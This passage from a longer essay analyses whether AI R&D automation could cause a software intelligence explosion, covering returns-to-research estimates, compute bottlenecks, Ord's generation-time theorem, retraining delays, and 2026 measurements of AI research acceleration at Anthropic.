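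Doubling times change faster when r is further from 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, describes a single AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (r is about 0.6), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (r is about 1.7), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months.

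A feedback loop that slows down can still be fast for a while. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. It considers this roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. These gains would come when AI could already do all the research, so an r below 1 is only somewhat reassuring.

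### How r differs from k

The variables r and k are easy to confuse because both have a threshold at 1. Yudkowsky's threshold, k = 1, separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows, while r = 1 separates growth that slows down from growth that speeds up.

| | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile with constant k | Dies out | Stays level | Grows exponentially |
| Closed software loop with constant r | Grows ever more slowly | Grows exponentially | Grows faster than exponentially |

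A pile with any constant k above 1 therefore grows exponentially, like a software loop with r equal to exactly 1. The pile can double every two minutes or every tenth of a second, and both speeds correspond to r = 1, because δ and C, not r, set the growth rate in the software equation.

A pile and a software loop differ even more below 1. In a subcritical pile, each neutron leads on average to a limited number of others, and the chain then ends. In a software loop with r below 1, efficiency still grows without limit, because a better algorithm stays in use and helps with all later research, whereas a pile uses up its neutrons. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, efficiency eventually grows as the tenth power of time.

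Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which each gain is half the one before, behaves like a pile with k = 0.5. Diminishing returns in the software equation are much milder, so progress would stop altogether only if it met some further obstacle, such as a limit on how efficient software can be.

The value of r also determines whether k rises or falls as AI improves. Suppose someone measured k for a software loop by dividing each month's gain in efficiency by the previous month's gain. If r were 1, k would stay constant, and if r were 1.2, it would keep rising. If r were 0.83, k would fall towards 1 but never below it, so the loop would remain supercritical forever without exploding.

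Growth at exactly r = 1 seems to require a coincidence, just as k = 1 does in a pile. Forethought suggests that people might still hold progress near that point by restricting AI research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing the rules when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns. They would be acting like reactor operators, but with far less practice and much cruder controls.

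### Estimating r from human research

Fermi could predict when his pile would become critical because he took measurements while it was still subcritical. Researchers can likewise estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. But Fermi measured the same pile he later started, whereas these estimates assume that AI researchers will face the same λ and β as human ones.

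Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared several ways of making the estimate. The simplest is to divide the two growth rates, which they recommend only for rough calculations. A more careful method adds random variation to Jones's equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. One of their cases is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, the computing power it needed to play at a given strength fell, with a sudden drop in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. To allow for such sudden changes, they used a random process that doesn't have to move smoothly.

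Forethought lists their central estimates for five fields:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data a system needs to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |

Forethought relies most on the estimate for computer vision, which is closest to present-day AI. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best of the five estimates doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. *GATE* takes about 1.25 as typical of the software results, the same value Davidson used in 2023.

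The statistical ranges leave out some of the uncertainty, because people disagree about what counts as research input. For a chess program, it might mean the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow measure often grows much faster, which gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues also report that often none of the measures of research input they tried fitted the data significantly better than the assumption that research effort made no difference. It almost certainly does make a difference, but in those fields the history is too short or noisy to measure how much.

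Software efficiency is also hard to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected recent estimates for language models, which range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to 10-fold a year for all improvements combined. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about two- to threefold a year. Dividing these growth rates gives a rough r for each combination:

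| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if staff doubles each year | r if staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold (training, another estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all improvements) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Not all staff are researchers, and the estimates cover different years, so none of these values is reliable by itself. Together they show that r can come out well below or well above 1, depending on which published figures one uses.

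### Forethought's revised estimate

Forethought's first report argued that the historical figures were too low because they left out improvements in what AI can do and techniques that developers apply after the main training run. It put r at about 1 to 4, then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where computing power stops growing.

Just over four months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) went through the adjustments one at a time:

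| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after its main training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy improvements on ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

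Some of these steps are based on evidence, while others are little more than guesses. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed.

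The final estimate is close to the first only because large adjustments in both directions nearly cancel. Without the factor of 9/16, it would be about 2.1. Forethought's simulations use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The evidence is too weak for the difference between those two probabilities to mean much.

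The second adjustment matters most for interpreting the result, because the derivation above counts only savings in the cost of running AI researchers. Forethought separately estimated r for savings of that kind at 1 to 2, but did not apply the last three adjustments in the table. With them, r would be about 0.3 to 0.6. Forethought's figures therefore imply that AI that only became cheaper to run would probably not cause accelerating progress. Acceleration depends on AI also becoming more capable, and on how many extra researchers that capability is worth, which is the hardest part to measure.

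### How much progress could fit into a year

The same report simulated AI progress after a company becomes able to replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It kept the company's computing power constant and ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The table shows how often AI progress that would take a given time at the recent pace happened in a shorter time.

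| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the yearly figures to 60% and 20%. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Forethought assumes that software has recently caused half of AI progress and extra computing power the other half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

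The chance that r is above 1 and the chance of three years of AI progress in one year are separate estimates, though both are about 60%. The second depends more on how much research speeds up as soon as it is automated. Forethought's median guess is that software research would immediately become eight times as fast. Even if r were exactly 1 and progress never accelerated again, one year would then bring eight years of software improvements, which counts as four years of AI progress.

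In the median case, the feedback loop adds surprisingly little to the initial speed-up from automation. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the remaining doublings. Forethought also assumes that extra research labour has strongly diminishing returns, because computing power for experiments doesn't grow. At its fastest, progress would therefore be at most about a third faster than just after automation.

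The eightfold speed-up is uncertain. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated speed-ups of 2-fold to 20-fold for AI progress as a whole, with an average of 5-fold, which corresponds to about 10-fold for software alone. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32, partly to be cautious and partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Ten years of progress in one year would require a high r and software efficiency that starts far below its limit. Forethought guesses that software efficiency could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. It argues that people learn with much less computation than AI systems, and that even human learning is inefficient because experts spend only a small part of their lives studying their subject. But the largest gain it could find in the historical data was about a hundredfold over three years, so the upper end of its range is extrapolation.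 Forethought's report lists the limit on software efficiency as an especially large source of uncertainty.

These results lie between the two sides of the 2008 debate. Progress in the median simulation is much faster than anything in the history of AI, but much slower than the takeoff over weeks or hours that Yudkowsky had in mind. Forethought thinks progress is unlikely to average 30 times today's pace over a year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. It doesn't put much faith in the exact percentages, which seems right given how uncertain the inputs are.

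### Several kinds of research at once

Even if software research has an r below 1, it may be part of a larger process that accelerates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

Suppose, for example, that software and chip design each improve at a rate proportional to their own level raised to the power 0.9. Alone, each field's percentage growth rate would fall over time. But if each field also speeds up research in the other by a factor equal to its own level raised to the power 0.2, and the two start at the same level, the exponents add up to 1.1 and both percentage growth rates rise. If better chips speed up software research but better software does nothing for chip research, both growth rates eventually fall.

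For larger networks, the exponents form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue plays the same role as the 1.1 in this example. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1. Davidson and colleagues also include the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automated all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and the equations reached infinity within six years.

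The result makes r = 1 for software a less important boundary than it first seems. If software research were just below the threshold, small contributions from other fields could push the whole network above it. The six-year figure is much less certain, because it depends on estimates of the returns to research in every field and the links between them.

### Partial automation

Today's AI does only part of the research, so r alone doesn't determine whether progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that covers this case. Progress accelerates with no growth in other inputs if the product of three numbers is above 1:

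1. The first is r.
2. The second is the percentage increase in effective research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable.
3. The third is the percentage increase in AI's capability when software efficiency rises by 1%.

Assuming that research labour equals C·A is equivalent to assuming that the second and third numbers multiply to 1. If people still do most of the research, the product is much smaller, because better AI adds only a little to total research effort. The loop can then be too weak to sustain acceleration even if r is well above 1.

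Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether current AI progress sustains its own acceleration, using an Epoch AI index that combines many capability tests into one score. They found that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. That is below the threshold, but the gain per point has been rising. Both figures are rough, and engineers' reports about their own productivity are weak evidence, so the rise is probably more informative than the exact size of the gap.

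They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. AI might become far better at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, including much of programming and mathematics, while improving at an ordinary pace elsewhere. Software progress would then accelerate with hardly any effect on world output, the measure Hanson and Christiano used.

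### Why r may not stay constant

The derivation treats λ and β as fixed, but both could change during a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of AI development than with others, which could produce short spurts of growth. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double. The acceleration might look self-sustaining until the other process took up nearly all the computing power.

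Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds a constant λ implausible. If λ were constant, doubling the number of researchers would always speed up progress by the same proportion, even if there were already billions of them. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

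He therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. One example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens when r is above 1 then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual condition holds and progress accelerates as before.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
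- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in the software loop, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks automated research would probably cause an explosion anyway. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their work instantly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. They may also become more intelligent, not just more numerous.

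Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find out when adding agents stops helping. Such experiments could separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problems. Historical data on human researchers often can't separate the two, because the number of researchers and the difficulty of their problems have risen together.

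## Compute limits and the time each improvement cycle takes

The condition r > 1 for accelerating software progress ignores the time each round of improvement takes and the fact that AIs doing the research need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking. The two main objections to a software explosion start from these omissions.

### How far labour can replace experiments

Machine learning is largely empirical, so researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new method works. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, many of them might spend most of their time waiting for results. Good ideas also become harder to find, so later improvements would take more experiments than earlier ones.

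Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, and research speed has a ceiling however many researchers there are. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The usual formula is the one Hanson used to combine growth modes:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

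K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, with today's level of each set to 1. The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows but computing power doesn't.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

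Economists have mostly estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, for other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that these estimates imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present speed of software research. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times. Progress would then slow as ideas ran out.

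The r needed for a software explosion also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that r > 1 is the right condition only if σ is above 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, in which case r would have to be above about 3. If σ is below 1, a software explosion is possible only if a constant number of human researchers could already produce one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

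### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and compared the amount of computing power per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. If companies use four times as much computing power per employee when its relative price halves, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

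Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes. Because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, they then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

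The two versions give different results because they price the same spending differently. One uses the price of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they can easily replace an expensive input with a cheap one. The other uses the cost of one full-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which buyers do when they can't manage without it.

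The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes a constant number of full-sized experiments, so the second version almost presupposes that companies didn't cut back as experiments became more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate of σ could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over the decade.

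Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out and with other price measures. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the second version. In the first version, however, calculating the price of computing power differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side of the threshold, so even this more favourable version doesn't rule out a ceiling.

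### Whether better researchers need less computing power

Forethought thinks that estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck. Those estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

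Better software can also reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if researchers have to test their ideas at the size of the largest models, because better algorithms make those models more capable without reducing the computing power they use. Forethought replies that the world's capacity for experiments near that size has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress has not slowed.

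The reply is good evidence against a σ near zero, because at that value extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period.

Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. A review by a University of Chicago group, published by Epoch AI, found that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and confirm the largest past advances, and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. It also lists possible ways around the limit, including better extrapolation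 from small experiments and methods that rely less on computing power.

*ComputeWise* (2026) tested how well AI agents use the chips they have by giving them nine research tasks on a simulated chip. Over 148 runs, 52% of the chip time went to necessary work, 22% went to unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. With no waste, the agents would have done about 1.9 times as much necessary work in the same time. The gain may well be smaller in ordinary research, because the experimenters kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time. Eliminating waste is also a one-off gain, so it can't sustain acceleration.

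Choosing better experiments could bring larger gains. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill by how much computing power it saves, and finds that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 does better when it thinks more. With the most thinking, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum setting, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% range was 0.86 to 2.18, so this extra thinking may not have helped. Thinking also uses chips, and a company with a fixed supply would have to divide them between its AI researchers and their experiments.

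*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that faster chips didn't improve the research of OpenAI's Codex agent. The average score an automated reviewer gave its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that poor experiment design held Codex back. But chips could still become the limit. If skill and computing power are complements, unskilled researchers gain little from extra chips, and chips become the limit only once the researchers are good.

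Forethought's best guess is that σ for AI research lies between about 0.83 and 1. In the table, those values make little difference when labour is 100 times today's level but a large difference at 100,000 times, so the bottleneck would limit the later stages of a software explosion more than its start. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range.

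### Measuring the limit directly

More analysis of past spending may not reduce the uncertainty much. In a November 2025 article summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much progress each makes. It could also check how often methods that work in small models still work in much larger ones.

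Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and suggest randomising the number of researchers as well. Because this would be expensive, they also propose two cheaper methods. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Such experiments may not be feasible at the largest scale, where they matter most, because only a few companies can pay for training runs of that size. A short trial could also make the bottleneck look worse than it is. Forethought notes that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because people need time to reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. After a month with a thousand extra AI researchers, a team might have only begun to learn how to use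 them.

### Why growth to infinity needs shrinking cycles

More chips would ease the compute bottleneck, but each improvement cycle would still take time. In Fermi's pile, delayed neutrons lengthened the average cycle, which kept growth slow enough to control. Ord analyses how cycle length affects AI growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. His term for the length of a cycle, "generation time", comes from chain reactions, population growth and epidemics. In population growth, it means the average age of parents when their children are born, and in epidemics, the average time from one infection to the infections it causes.

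In AI development, generation time is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. It could be seconds when an agent improves the software tools around it, months when a company trains a new model, or decades when engineers develop a new way of making chips.

The growth equation dA/dt = c·A^p has no generation time, so every gain, however small, immediately starts to produce further gains. Ord instead uses a model in which AI stays at one level of capability until a cycle ends, then jumps to the next. The table compares three cases in which the first cycle takes 12 months. Later cycles either stay the same length, shrink to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first, or halve each time.

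| Cycles completed | Months if cycles stay the same | Months if cycle n takes 12/n | Months if cycles halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 10 | 120 | 35 | 23.98 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 62 | just under 24 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 90 | just under 24 |

Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then. This happens only in the last column, where all the cycles together take 24 months. In the middle column, the cycles become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit.

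Growth can still be faster than exponential in every column. Suppose capability starts at 2 and is squared in each cycle. With constant 12-month cycles, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first four years, and after ten years it has 309 digits. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability is finite at every date. If the first cycle takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, capability reaches infinity within 24 months even if each cycle adds only 1.

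Ord's theorem requires two conditions for improvement to reach infinity at a finite date. The lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite time, and the gains from all the cycles must add up to infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a similar result for computers that design faster computers. Speed does not reach infinity in finite time if each generation's speed is proportional to its number in the series, but it does if speed is proportional to the square of that number.

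Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level, and capability never becomes infinite. In the second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, which becomes infinite after about a century. Yet if both start at 1, the first passes a 600-digit number in just over two years, while the second has reached only about 70 after fifty years. Whether a model reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast or dangerous the growth would be in the years people care about.

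### The time it takes to retrain

Training a new leading model takes about three months, but this may not set a minimum on the length of an improvement cycle. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve. Developers normally use more efficient algorithms to train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. If algorithms became twice as efficient, developers could instead train a model as capable as the previous one with half the computation, in half the time.

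Davidson's rough median estimate is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling of efficiency, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two.

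The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have a reason to shorten their training runs. Davidson simulated this with software improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months his model takes to reach infinity.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
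|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI can improve a lot without retraining. Developers can make some improvements without retraining, such as giving a model better tools or making it cheaper to run.

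His answer shows that progress can accelerate despite retraining, but not that training time can keep falling. He assumes developers can spread training over many chips, and says retraining could delay an explosion much more if they can't. Ord expects training time to reach a limit eventually.

Forethought's guesses about software imply such a limit. If each halving of the cycle requires six doublings of efficiency, and software can improve by a factor of 10^6, a 100-day training run could shrink only to about ten days. If software can improve by a factor of 10^16, the run could shrink to about five hours. Either length would allow extremely fast progress, but neither is close to zero.

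### From one steady rate to another

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make the cycle arbitrarily short. Some loops are already very quick, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of improvements if the model underneath stays the same. He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

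1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. Cycles become shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length. If each one still improves AI by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, at a machine pace.
4. AI approaches a limit, and growth levels off.

Suppose each cycle doubles capability, and cycles start at 12 months and become 20% shorter each time until they reach a minimum of one month. The transition from doubling every year to doubling every month takes eleven cycles, or about four and a half years.

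A feedback loop with a minimum cycle time therefore produces the same shape of curve as a change of growth mode, in which one steady exponential rate gives way to a much faster one. This supplies a mechanism, which Hanson's fitted modes lacked. It also suggests that, if the gain per cycle stays the same, the growth rate would rise by the ratio of the old cycle time to the new one, so there is no particular reason to expect the speed-up to match the jumps that came with farming and industry. Only the shapes of the curves are alike, since Ord's model describes AI capability and Hanson's describes the output of the world economy.

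Growth could level off well before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. The possible ceilings Ord lists include the performance limits of silicon chips and of neural networks, and a lack of training data for some skills. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

### What measurements can't settle

Because Ord's theorem depends on every future cycle, he concludes that data from a limited period can't confirm or rule out an approach to infinity without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. For example, monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability stays finite at every date.

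Ord still counts an estimate of r above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and one below it as some evidence against, but he would also look at how r is changing and how far cycles could shrink. Near the threshold, a small measurement error can reverse the forecast. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error. These reports seem useful even if the theorem's distinction between finite and infinite growth never matters in practice, because a falling cycle time would be a direct sign of acceleration.

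The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon is similar to the average time a machine runs before it fails. It would become infinite if an AI never failed at the kind of task tested, but that AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Ord finally warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the growth curve kept its shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A three-month lead over a rival would equal two and a half years of earlier progress, making it more likely that one developer pulls far ahead. Developers would have less time for safety research, and society would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

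## Measured changes in AI research, economic growth and developers' leads

If an intelligence explosion worked like Fermi's pile, AI research would speed up ever more steeply near a critical point, perhaps with no earlier sign in economic statistics. If it worked like the arrival of farming or industry, world output would start growing at a new, faster rate, and rivals would soon share in that growth. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published most of the relevant figures. The results for research speed differ greatly depending on whether one counts code, completed tasks or overall progress.

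### Code written and tasks completed

The largest measured changes are in code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

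Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed to write it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

Completed tasks are closer to research. The second row of this table comes from Anthropic figures that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites, and the other rows come from *When AI builds itself*.

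| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Research and development (R&D) work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Average speed-up of code that trains a small AI model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |
| AI suggested a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

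A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up on the third task, so Claude is far better than people at it. But that task has a fixed goal and an automatic check. Claude was also the judge in the first and last rows, and the last row covers only 129 moments at which researchers had taken a wrong turn. The last row shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers' judgement.

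AI agents can do well on a research task without making comparable progress in AI. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with the 23% that two researchers had closed in about a week. However, the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with no AI. The median answer was four times as much, which the company thinks was somewhat too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions poorly. Randomised trials would be better, but METR (2026) reported in February that its trials with software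 developers had become unreliable, although newer models probably do speed developers up.

### Overall progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows a yearly gain of about 15 points before October 2025 and 29 after it.

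Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and pooling models from all developers gives only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably helped to start it. According to 凤凰网, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the rise in the scores much better than its cause.

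According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

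Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the company's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. Slow public progress is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration inside a company.

The AI Futures Project's 10 November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), infers from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. It stresses that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

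A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that software accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, and that σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, is 1. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software research must be 2.4 times as fast, which requires almost six times as much research labour. The fourfold gain that staff reported in March would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. The figures for code, personal output and overall progress are therefore roughly compatible, even though they range from 8 down to 1.7.

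### Reading the speed-up as a value of k

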